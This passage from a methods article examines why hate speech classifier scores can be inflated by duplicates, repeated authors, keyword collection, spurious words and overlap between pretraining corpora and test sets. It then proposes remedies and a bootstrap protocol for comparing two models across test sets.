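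Arango and colleagues estimate that such a program would catch only 38% of hateful test tweets. But 38% is the share of all hateful tweets that have copies in both the training and test sets. Nearly all the others have no copy in the test set, so they don't count toward recall. The program would therefore catch more than 38%, and the mistake was even more serious than their estimate implies.

Neither system used a pretrained language model, so none of these drops can come from overlap with a language model's corpus.

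### Repeated authors

Two users wrote 65% of the hateful tweets in the Waseem and Hovy dataset. A classifier can score well by learning those users' favourite topics and phrases. Arango and colleagues calculate that a program that recognised only these two people, and labelled everyone else's tweets harmless, would get an F1 of 87%.

When each author's tweets were placed entirely in either the training set or the test set, the 2017 system detected only 15% of hateful tweets and the 2018 system 3.5%. About half the tweets in the new test sets were hateful, compared with a third in the whole dataset. This difference affects macro-F1 but not recall, so the systems' low recall shows that they failed on new authors.

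Arango and colleagues then limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from the Davidson dataset. With about half as much training data, F1 for the hateful class on HatEval rose from 21 to 53 for the 2017 system and from 22 to 62 for the 2018 system. Much of this gain came from flagging more tweets, both hateful and harmless. The share of harmless tweets that the 2017 system left unflagged fell from 96% to 42%, and macro-F1 rose by only 4 points.

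### Keywords and misleading words

Dataset builders often find hateful tweets by searching for words they expect those tweets to contain. This can make harmless words predict the label. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that the Waseem and Hovy dataset contains many sexist tweets about women as football commentators. In that dataset, "football" and "commentator" occur almost only in abusive tweets.

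Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 other tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% as abusive, though at most 5% were. Removing 25 misleading words from the dataset lowered F1 from 80.5 to 74.7, while removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3.

Researchers can look for such words with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(t, c) = log₂ [p(t, c) / (p(t) × p(c))]

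Here p(t, c) is the share of texts that contain word t and belong to class c. If 30% of all comments are toxic but 90% of comments containing "football" are, the PMI of "football" and "toxic" is log₂(0.9 / 0.3), or 1.58. If comments containing "football" are no more toxic than others, the PMI is 0.

A high PMI does not prove that a word is misleading, since slurs have one too. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) had two people sort the 200 most predictive tokens in datasets from four platforms into slurs and words such as "kill", names of groups such as "women", and incidental words such as "people". They then fine-tuned BERT on data in which a placeholder replaced some of these words.

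Replacing group names greatly reduced false alarms. After the replacement, a model trained on Twitter and tested on a white supremacist forum wrongly flagged 12% of harmless posts that mentioned a group, down from 40%. But macro-F1 also fell, from 67.7 to 63.1. Replacing incidental words gave mixed results.

On a white supremacist forum, a group's name is some evidence of hate, though treating it as proof would wrongly flag harmless posts. So if a classifier's score drops when a word is removed, that does not show the original score was inflated by that amount. Checking whether the word still predicts the label in the target text is a better test.

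*UNMASK* (2026) extends the search beyond single words. It uses a language model to suggest patterns in training texts that should not matter for the task, each with a rule that a program can check. Another language model then edits texts to test whether a pattern affects the classifier's answer.

Some drops in score are harder to explain. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) splits a hate speech dataset by a model's internal representations instead of at random. Scores fall, but differences in which groups the posts target do not explain why.

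### Two test sets for HatEval

HatEval, a set of tweets about women and immigrants, has an official test set that differs from its training data. Shubeli and colleagues used both the official set and a random split of the training data. They started with BERT models fine-tuned on a different dataset, then adapted them to HatEval with labels from LLaMA-3, a large language model, plus 2,000 human labels. They also prompted LLaMA-3 to classify the tweets itself. These are the AUC scores:

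| Classifier | Random split | Official test set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first trained on Davidson | 0.871 | 0.657 | −0.214 |
| BERT, first trained on HateXplain | 0.865 | 0.683 | −0.182 |
| LLaMA-3, prompted | 0.799 | 0.763 | −0.036 |

Both BERT models score higher than LLaMA-3 on the random split but lower on the official test set. The BERT model first trained on Davidson goes from 0.072 ahead to 0.106 behind.

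Stappen, Brunn and Schuller (2020), in *Cross-lingual Zero- and Few-shot Hate Speech Detection Utilising Frozen Transformer Language Models*, had already found a likely reason. The table shows how often tweets containing certain phrases have the label "hateful":

| Phrase | Training and validation sets | Official test set |
|---|---|---|
| "build the wall" or "build that wall" | 97% | 35% |
| "illegal aliens" | 89% | 33% |
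| "MAGA" | 88% | 29% |
| A common insult for women | 79% | 46% |

A classifier trained on HatEval can learn that "build the wall" nearly always means "hateful". That works on a random split, where the test tweets follow the same pattern, but causes many false alarms on the official test set. Stappen and colleagues trained a simple network that caught 94% of the hateful tweets in the official set but also flagged 1,564 harmless ones, about nine in ten. Of these false alarms, 80% contained at least one of the phrases they examined.

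Pretraining is a poor explanation for BERT's drop, because the model had the same pretraining in both tests. The phrases are equally familiar in both sets, and only their labels differ. A model cannot learn from unlabelled text that a slogan is hateful in one half of a benchmark and usually harmless in the other, so BERT must have learned the pattern from HatEval's training data.

LLaMA-3's much smaller drop fits this explanation, since the team gave it no labelled HatEval tweets. But it is an imperfect control, because nobody outside Meta knows whether LLaMA-3's training data included HatEval, and many of the benchmark's tweets are in the Dolma corpus. The official tweets may also be harder for other reasons.

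Atapattu, Herath and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of the split more directly in *Automated Detection of Cyberbullying Against Women and Immigrants and Cross-domain Adaptability*. Their classifier, based on a small version of BERT, got an F1 of 0.49 on HatEval's official test set. They then pooled all of HatEval's tweets, split them at random and retrained the classifier, and its F1 rose to 0.73. The winner of the HatEval competition had scored 0.65 on the official set, but the two systems scored about the same on the random split. The gap between them changed by about 0.16, more than four times as much as in the Korean comparison, although neither system's pretraining had changed.

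Atapattu et al. and Stappen et al. both treat the official split as the problem and recommend reshuffling. Reshuffling makes sense for comparing methods on one fixed collection of tweets. But a moderator's next batch of posts will not be a random sample of the last one, and a reshuffled test set does not show how much a classifier depends on particular slogans. If the goal is to classify future posts, the random-split score is probably the inflated one.

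### Pretraining and fine-tuning data compared

Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, fine-tuned several models on tweets from a range of hate speech datasets. The models included RoBERTa and TimeLMs, a version of RoBERTa further pretrained on tweets. If familiar vocabulary strongly affected scores, TimeLMs should have had a large advantage. When both were trained on the combined data, TimeLMs averaged 70.7 macro-F1 over 12 test sets and RoBERTa averaged 69.7. TimeLMs scored higher on nine of the 12.

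Changing the fine-tuning data had much larger effects. BERTweet, trained on one set of sexist tweets, scored 87% on that set's test data and only 52% on another sexism dataset. Trained on a dataset called Measuring Hate Speech, BERTweet scored 89.3 on that dataset's test set and averaged 55.5 on the other 11. An SVM, an older type of classifier that uses no pretrained language model, fell from 80.0 to 46.8. Both drops were 33 to 34 points, so pretraining is unlikely to be the main reason. Class balance explains some of the fall, since one of the other test sets is almost entirely hateful.

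Shubeli and colleagues provide a similar comparison. They fine-tuned BERT on each of three datasets and tested it on the other two:

| Training | Average AUC on the other datasets |
|---|---|
| Labelled texts from the original dataset only | 0.672 |
| The same, after extra pretraining on unlabelled texts from the new dataset | 0.711 |
| Original labels, then 2,000 labelled texts from the new dataset | 0.891 |

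The extra pretraining increased vocabulary overlap with the test data without supplying any labels. It raised AUC by 0.039 on average, but most of that gain came from one of the six dataset pairs. Training on labels from the new dataset raised AUC by 0.219. Models like KcBERT, which are pretrained on millions of similar comments, might gain more from overlap than BERT did from a few thousand.

New labels help partly because they teach the model the new dataset's rules. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) points out that datasets differ in what counts as abuse and in how annotators label it. A classifier that has learned to flag all insults may lose points on a dataset that counts only attacks on groups, even if it recognises every insult.

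### A test for each cause

Moving to a different dataset changes the authors, topics, vocabulary and labelling rules all at once. A lower score there shows that the original score does not carry over, but not why. Narrower tests can separate the causes:

| Possible cause of a high score | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary overlap with the pretraining corpus | Pretrain copies of one model on different corpora, fine-tune them identically and score them on several benchmarks | Each copy does best on the benchmark closest to its corpus |
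| Copied test texts or leaked labels in pretraining | Train the same model with and without the test texts, or write a new test set that people and programs cannot distinguish from the old one | The score is higher with the test texts, or on the old set |
| Test data used while building the classifier | Set the test texts aside before any other step, then retrain | The score falls |
| Duplicates in the training and test sets | Remove near-copies from the training set and retrain | The score falls, mainly on test texts that had copies |
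| Repeated authors | Put each author's texts in only one set | Recall falls on new authors |
| Keyword-based collection | Run the classifier on random posts that contain the search terms | It flags many harmless posts |
| Words that predict labels in only one dataset | Compare each word's PMI in the benchmark and the target text, then edit the word out of test texts | The PMI differs, and the edits change the classifier's answers |
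| Different labelling rules | Have the same annotators relabel samples from both datasets | The gap between datasets shrinks |
| Different class balance | Compare AUC, or recall and false positive rate, instead of F1 | The gap between test sets shrinks |

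## Designing comparisons that overlap distorts less

Researchers can make comparisons fairer by writing new test texts, testing on several platforms, giving every model the same extra training text, or removing test texts that occur in the training data. Most of these remedies reduce the effect of copied texts, but only some reduce the effect of shared vocabulary. Pretraining identical models on different corpora is the most convincing remedy, but it costs too much for someone who only wants to choose a classifier.

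*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types by which remedies fail to stop it. Keeping a test set private stops only the type in which the test items themselves get into the training data. It doesn't stop "distributional" contamination, where the test items are new but the training data contains many items that follow the same pattern. For example, models that do well on new mathematical word problems often fail when somebody changes the names or numbers. A classifier that recognises insults only in one website's slang would have a similar weakness.

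### Paying people to write test texts

Yang and colleagues paid people to write the sentences in APEACH, so that the test set would not come from any website. The workers used a web page:

1. The worker picks one of ten topics, which the team adapted from the code of conduct of a Korean programming conference. The page shuffles the list every time, because people tend to pick the first item.
2. The page tells the worker whether to write a hateful or a harmless sentence. A harmless one may still be controversial, such as a complaint about people who demean the Black Lives Matter movement.
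3. A classifier guesses whether the sentence is hateful, and the worker confirms or corrects the guess. If the worker's answer differs from the assigned label, the system discards the sentence.
4. Three reviewers check the sentences that remain.

The classifier used in building APEACH was meant to keep workers attentive, so it did not have to be accurate. The team trained it on about 500,000 web texts labelled automatically with a list of about 200 profanities. Its F1 on the finished dataset was only 0.59.

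Of the 230 people who tried APEACH's ten-sentence tutorial, 154 went on to the main task. Each could write at most 40 sentences, about 1% of the final set, so no author can dominate it the way two users dominate the hateful tweets in the Waseem and Hovy dataset. A crowdsourcing company managed the workers, who stayed anonymous to the researchers. At about 20 US cents per sentence, the 3,770 sentences would have cost roughly $750, not counting the reviewers' time.

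Having workers write new benchmark examples is cheap and should keep copied text to a minimum. It probably also reduces vocabulary overlap with any one website, although the workers presumably picked up much of their slang online.

The main weakness of sentences written to order is that their writers have no real target and no thread to reply to, so they do not write like angry commenters. Some wrote polite statements of a stereotype. A classifier that does well on such sentences could still do badly on a real comment section.

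Workers also found it hard to write harmless sentences about sensitive topics. In the main phase, reviewers rejected the labels of 116 of the 1,502 sentences that workers had written as harmless, but only 1 of the 1,500 written as hateful. Yang and colleagues say in one place that they dropped such sentences and in another that they gave them the opposite label. These are borderline cases, so the choice could affect scores a little.

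APEACH has also been online with its labels since 2022. A model pretrained on a later copy of the web may have trained on the sentences and their labels, so the dataset gives newer models less protection than it gave the seven in the original comparison.

### Machine-written, recent and private texts

A language model can write test sentences even more cheaply, as one did for ToxiGen. But the model's vocabulary comes from its training data, which may resemble the corpora of some of the classifiers under test. People still have to check the labels, and a published set becomes less useful over time, as APEACH does.

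Comments posted after a model's training cutoff cannot be in its training data, so they are a good check for copying. Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten programming problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. But every new model has a later cutoff, so somebody has to keep paying for new texts, and scores from different years are then hard to compare.

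Testing on recent comments does little to reduce vocabulary overlap. Next month's comments on a news site will mostly use the same words as last month's, so a model pretrained on news comments, such as KcBERT, would keep its advantage. Recent comments are therefore the right test for a classifier meant for that site, but a poor test of general skill at detecting hate speech.

Private test sets have the same limitation, and outsiders have to trust the owner that the labels are sensible. Some benchmark builders instead put a unique marker, called a canary string, in their files so that developers can filter those files out of pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues point out that copies often lack the marker and that the original sources never had it. A canary string in the BEEP! file would not have kept the news pages out of pretraining corpora.

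Editing the test texts targets vocabulary more directly. Angulo and colleagues recommend selecting a set of edits before scoring that should not affect the right answer, then reporting scores on both the original and the edited items. For toxicity, researchers could replace a site's nicknames, abbreviations and slang insults with standard words. If one model's lead shrinks on the edited comments, that model probably relied on the familiar words. Annotators would have to relabel the edited comments, because a standard insult can be milder or harsher than the slang it replaces. The edited comments may also read oddly, which could affect one model more than another.

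### Testing on several platforms

Using test sets from several platforms makes it less likely that one site's slang decides the result, but averaging the scores can hide important differences between the sets. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on different web corpora and tested it on nine general benchmarks. The model trained on DCLM scored 1.65 points higher on average than the one trained on FineWeb. More than four-fifths of that difference came from two sets of school science questions, and the FineWeb model scored slightly higher on three of the other benchmarks.

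An average also depends on which test sets exist, and most toxicity test sets come from Twitter. Suppose a model leads by 0.03 on each of four Twitter datasets and trails by 0.05 on one set of forum comments. Its average lead is 0.014, which would mislead anybody who runs a forum. It is better to publish each model's score on each test set, optionally with the average.

Datasets define toxicity differently, and making their definitions agree changes what the test measures. Shubeli and colleagues reduced three datasets to "hate" and "not hate". In the Davidson dataset, they counted a tweet as hateful if most annotators had called it merely offensive but at least one had called it hate speech. Such tweets make up 69.8% of their hateful examples. This is a reasonable way to get enough examples, but a classifier that follows the original majority labels would get these tweets wrong. Having the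 same annotators relabel a sample from every platform avoids the problem but costs more.

### Giving every model the same exposure

Researchers can continue pretraining every model on the same unlabelled text from the benchmark's source before fine-tuning. The comparison then tests which model is better once all of them have trained on comments like the benchmark's.

The Korean comparison would suit this approach because Moon and colleagues released 2 million unlabelled comments from the same site as BEEP!. A team could remove any comments that are in the benchmark, continue pretraining KcBERT-Large and KoELECTRA on the rest, and then fine-tune both models as before. If KoELECTRA caught up with KcBERT-Large on BEEP!, lack of exposure to such comments probably explained a large part of its original deficit.

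If KoELECTRA did not catch up, the result would be harder to interpret. KcBERT's corpus has about 89 million sentences, so 2 million comments would not make the two models' exposure equal. KoELECTRA would also keep a tokenizer built for more formal text. In one of Dubey's experiments, a second pass over the unlabelled texts turned a gain into a loss, so the number of passes needs to be checked on validation data for each model.

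Training identical models from scratch on different corpora measures how much the corpus itself affects the score. Longpre and colleagues did this for toxicity with filtered and unfiltered text, and Kim and colleagues did it for general benchmarks. It is the better way to find a cause, but it helps little in choosing a finished model. It also takes a lot of compute. Gowtham and colleagues needed about 1.2 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their model on DCLM, which is roughly a month on one high-end GPU. Three corpora with five random seeds each would take fifteen times as much. A model the size of KcBERT-Base would need far less.

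Models that share a corpus are useful as a control. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) released four models of different sizes and designs, all pretrained on the same 22 trillion tokens, including two pairs that received identical batches of data. Researchers could measure how much the score gap between two such models changes from one toxicity benchmark to another. For models with different corpora, overlap would be a plausible explanation only if the gap changed by more than that.

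### Removing matched texts

Removing copied texts from a test set takes three precautions:

- Fix the matching rule before seeing any scores. Otherwise it is too easy to settle on the rule that gives the most welcome result.
- Try a looser and a stricter rule, and report how many texts each one flags.
- Report every model's score before and after the removal.

Developers need to publish their rules for removing overlap because these rules differ so much. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes a small model whose developers rejected a training example if it shared a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark item and at least 60% of the tokens matched in order. They removed 23 examples in the last stage and call the check "not a proof of zero contamination". The K2 Team looked for runs of 8 tokens, gave rare runs more weight, and removed and logged all 88,625 documents that scored 0.85 or higher. The two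 corpora differ enormously in size, so these counts do not show which rule is stricter.

The K2 Team also removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results. These benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, but not toxicity. Developers can therefore truthfully call a corpus "decontaminated" even if it contains a whole hate speech dataset.

Removing contaminated items may change a model's score only slightly but still affect how it compares with another model. *IronLLM* (2026) reports that removing such items changed most of its benchmark scores by no more than 2.5 points, and concludes that contamination had a limited impact. That may be fair for a model's overall results, but KcBERT-Large led KoELECTRA by only 3.75 points on BEEP!, and a 2.5-point change in one model's score could erase most of such a lead. Researchers who compare two models should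 remove any text found in either model's corpus, then score both models on the same remaining texts.

Even a perfect search for benchmark text would leave vocabulary overlap in place. In *FLUX*, for example, Gowtham and colleagues searched about 62 million documents and removed 243 that contained text from nine benchmarks. They also trained a filter to prefer documents similar in meaning to the same benchmarks' training questions, and they kept a document if either this filter or a general quality filter scored it highly enough.

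This is not improper, since the team did not use the test questions. The model trained on the resulting corpus beat the DCLM model by 1.44 points on average, but the team also changed several other steps and does not report how much this filter contributed. The developers deliberately made the corpus more like the tests, though it may well contain no copied test questions. KcBERT's corpus of news comments similarly resembles BEEP!, whether or not it contains the BEEP! comments themselves.

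### Disclosure, and what to do without it

Researchers need access to a corpus to search it or count its words. Zhang and colleagues checked the main language model of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. A developer passed if it had released the training data, or if it had reported overlap with its test sets and explained its method. Nine passed, four by releasing data and five by publishing an analysis or filtering out test data beforehand. The standard was low because the team did not judge the quality of the methods.

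*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found less disclosure of overlap than the earlier count. It scored 13 companies on 100 points, one of which was for measuring and disclosing the overlap between training data and capability tests. No company earned that point, including IBM, which scored 95 overall. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer had all passed the earlier check. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the models and criteria changed and the newer one leaves out some nonprofit developers that release their data. Still, the average overall transparency score also fell, from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

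Both counts mainly concern test data that occurs in the training data, so a developer could pass without disclosing anything about vocabulary. A table of word frequencies would fill that gap with little effort. A 1% sample was enough for Kim and colleagues to measure cross-entropy, so a developer could publish word counts from a small sample without releasing the text.

Other researchers often don't know the answer, and the short form that Angulo and colleagues propose publishing with each score lets them enter "unknown". Two outside coders checked 41 model reports and evaluation papers and found none that dealt with all five types of contamination. The coders often disagreed with each other, so the audit gives only a rough picture.

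Researchers can test a closed model for copied text by giving it the start of a benchmark item and seeing whether it completes the rest, or by checking whether it assigns the items a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one. Zhang and colleagues warn that these tests may miss text that occurs only a few times, and that a developer can train a model not to reveal its training data. The tests also look for memorised items, so they don't measure the model's familiarity with slang.

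Website operators can more simply label a sample of their own recent comments and test every classifier on it, without needing to know why one does better. The rarer toxic comments are, the more comments they need to label. If 0.7% of posts are hateful, as on Twitter in *HATEDAY*, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about 70 hateful ones. Operators can reduce the labelling by oversampling posts that any of the classifiers rates highly, as long as they include some of the rest and weight the results to correct for the selection.

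### A protocol for two models and two test sets

Suppose model A was pretrained on news comments and model B on an encyclopedia. A research team has 5,000 labelled news comments and 5,000 labelled forum comments, and it wants to know whether vocabulary overlap exaggerates A's lead on the news comments. The same annotators labelled both sets under the same rules. The figures below are invented.

**Step 1: measure the overlap.** The team does this before it scores either model, with the same word splitting throughout.

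| | News comments | Forum comments |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with A's corpus | 10.6 bits | 11.4 bits |
| Cross-entropy with B's corpus | 11.5 bits | 11.6 bits |
| A's advantage | 0.9 bits | 0.2 bits |
| Test texts found in A's corpus | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Test texts found in B's corpus | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Test texts found with their labels | none | none |

Subtracting A's cross-entropy from B's on each test set removes the set's own entropy, so the team can compare A's advantage across the two sets. A's corpus is closer than B's to both sets, but its advantage is 0.7 bits larger on the news comments. If overlap matters, A's lead in classifier scores should be larger there too. The team removes the copied texts from both test sets before continuing.

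The second step is to fine-tune each model ten times, using the same labelled comments for both models and a new random seed for each run. Yang and colleagues trained all their models with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.00005, which may have suited some models better than others. It is fairer to try the same number of settings for each model and choose the best on validation data.

The choice of method should not depend on test scores. For each pair of datasets, Shubeli and colleagues report whichever of their combined labelling methods had the highest test AUC, which tends to inflate the result. They repeated the adaptation stage with three seeds but trained the starting classifier for each dataset only once, so their results do not include variation from training that classifier.

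If labelled data is scarce, each run should also draw a new training sample. With a single training sample per task, Dubey found spurious effects that changed the odds of a correct answer by about 4% or more, while neighbouring entries on a similar benchmark's leaderboard differ by only about 3% on average.

**Step 3: compute the gap change and its interval.** The team uses AUC, so that class balance does not affect the result.

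| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | 0.905 | 0.875 | 0.030 |
| Forum comments | 0.862 | 0.858 | 0.004 |

The gap change is 0.030 − 0.004 = 0.026. A paired bootstrap shows how much of it could be chance:

```
function gap_change(runsA, runsB, news, forum):
    a1 = mean AUC of runsA on news;  a2 = mean AUC of runsA on forum
    b1 = mean AUC of runsB on news;  b2 = mean AUC of runsB on forum
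    return (a1 − b1) − (a2 − b2)

repeat 10,000 times:
    news  = draw toxic and harmless news comments, allowing repeats
    forum = draw toxic and harmless forum comments, allowing repeats
    runsA = draw ten runs of model A, allowing repeats
    runsB = draw ten runs of model B, allowing repeats
    record gap_change(runsA, runsB, news, forum)

print the middle 95% of the recorded values
```

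Each draw contains the same number of toxic comments and the same number of harmless comments as the original set. The bootstrap is "paired" because both models get the same redrawn comments, so a comment that is hard for both has little effect on the gap. If many comments come from the same article, as in BEEP!, the team should redraw whole articles, since comments on one article tend to resemble each other.

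With sets of this size and models that mostly make the same mistakes, the interval might run from 0.014 to 0.038. With only 471 news comments, it would be about twice as wide and barely exclude zero.

**Step 4 repeats the calculation for two models pretrained on the same corpus**, such as two sizes of model A. Overlap should have little effect on the gap between them, so a large change in that gap would have to come mainly from something else, such as model size, topic or labels.

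**Step 5: limit the claim to what the results support.** The team writes down these rules before scoring.

| Result | What the team may claim |
|---|---|
| The interval includes zero | There is no clear change. The team may say that the lead is about the same on both sets only if the whole interval lies within a margin it chose in advance, such as −0.01 to 0.01. |
| The interval excludes zero, but one of the corpora is closed | A's lead differs between the two sets, for unknown reasons. |
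| The interval excludes zero, but models with the same corpus show a similar change | The two test sets differ in ways that can move gaps this much. The result is not evidence of an overlap effect. |
| The interval excludes zero, A leads by more where its overlap advantage is larger, and models with the same corpus show little change | The result fits an overlap effect, but other differences between the models could also explain it. |
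| Identical models pretrained on different corpora show the same pattern | Exposure to this kind of text improves scores on it. A claim about vocabulary alone would need corpora that differ only in their words. |

By these rules, the Korean comparison shows only that KcBERT-Large's lead over KoELECTRA was smaller on APEACH in a single run of each model. To claim more, Yang and colleagues would need to repeat the fine-tuning and measure the overlap of KoELECTRA's corpus, both of which take much less compute than pretraining a new model.
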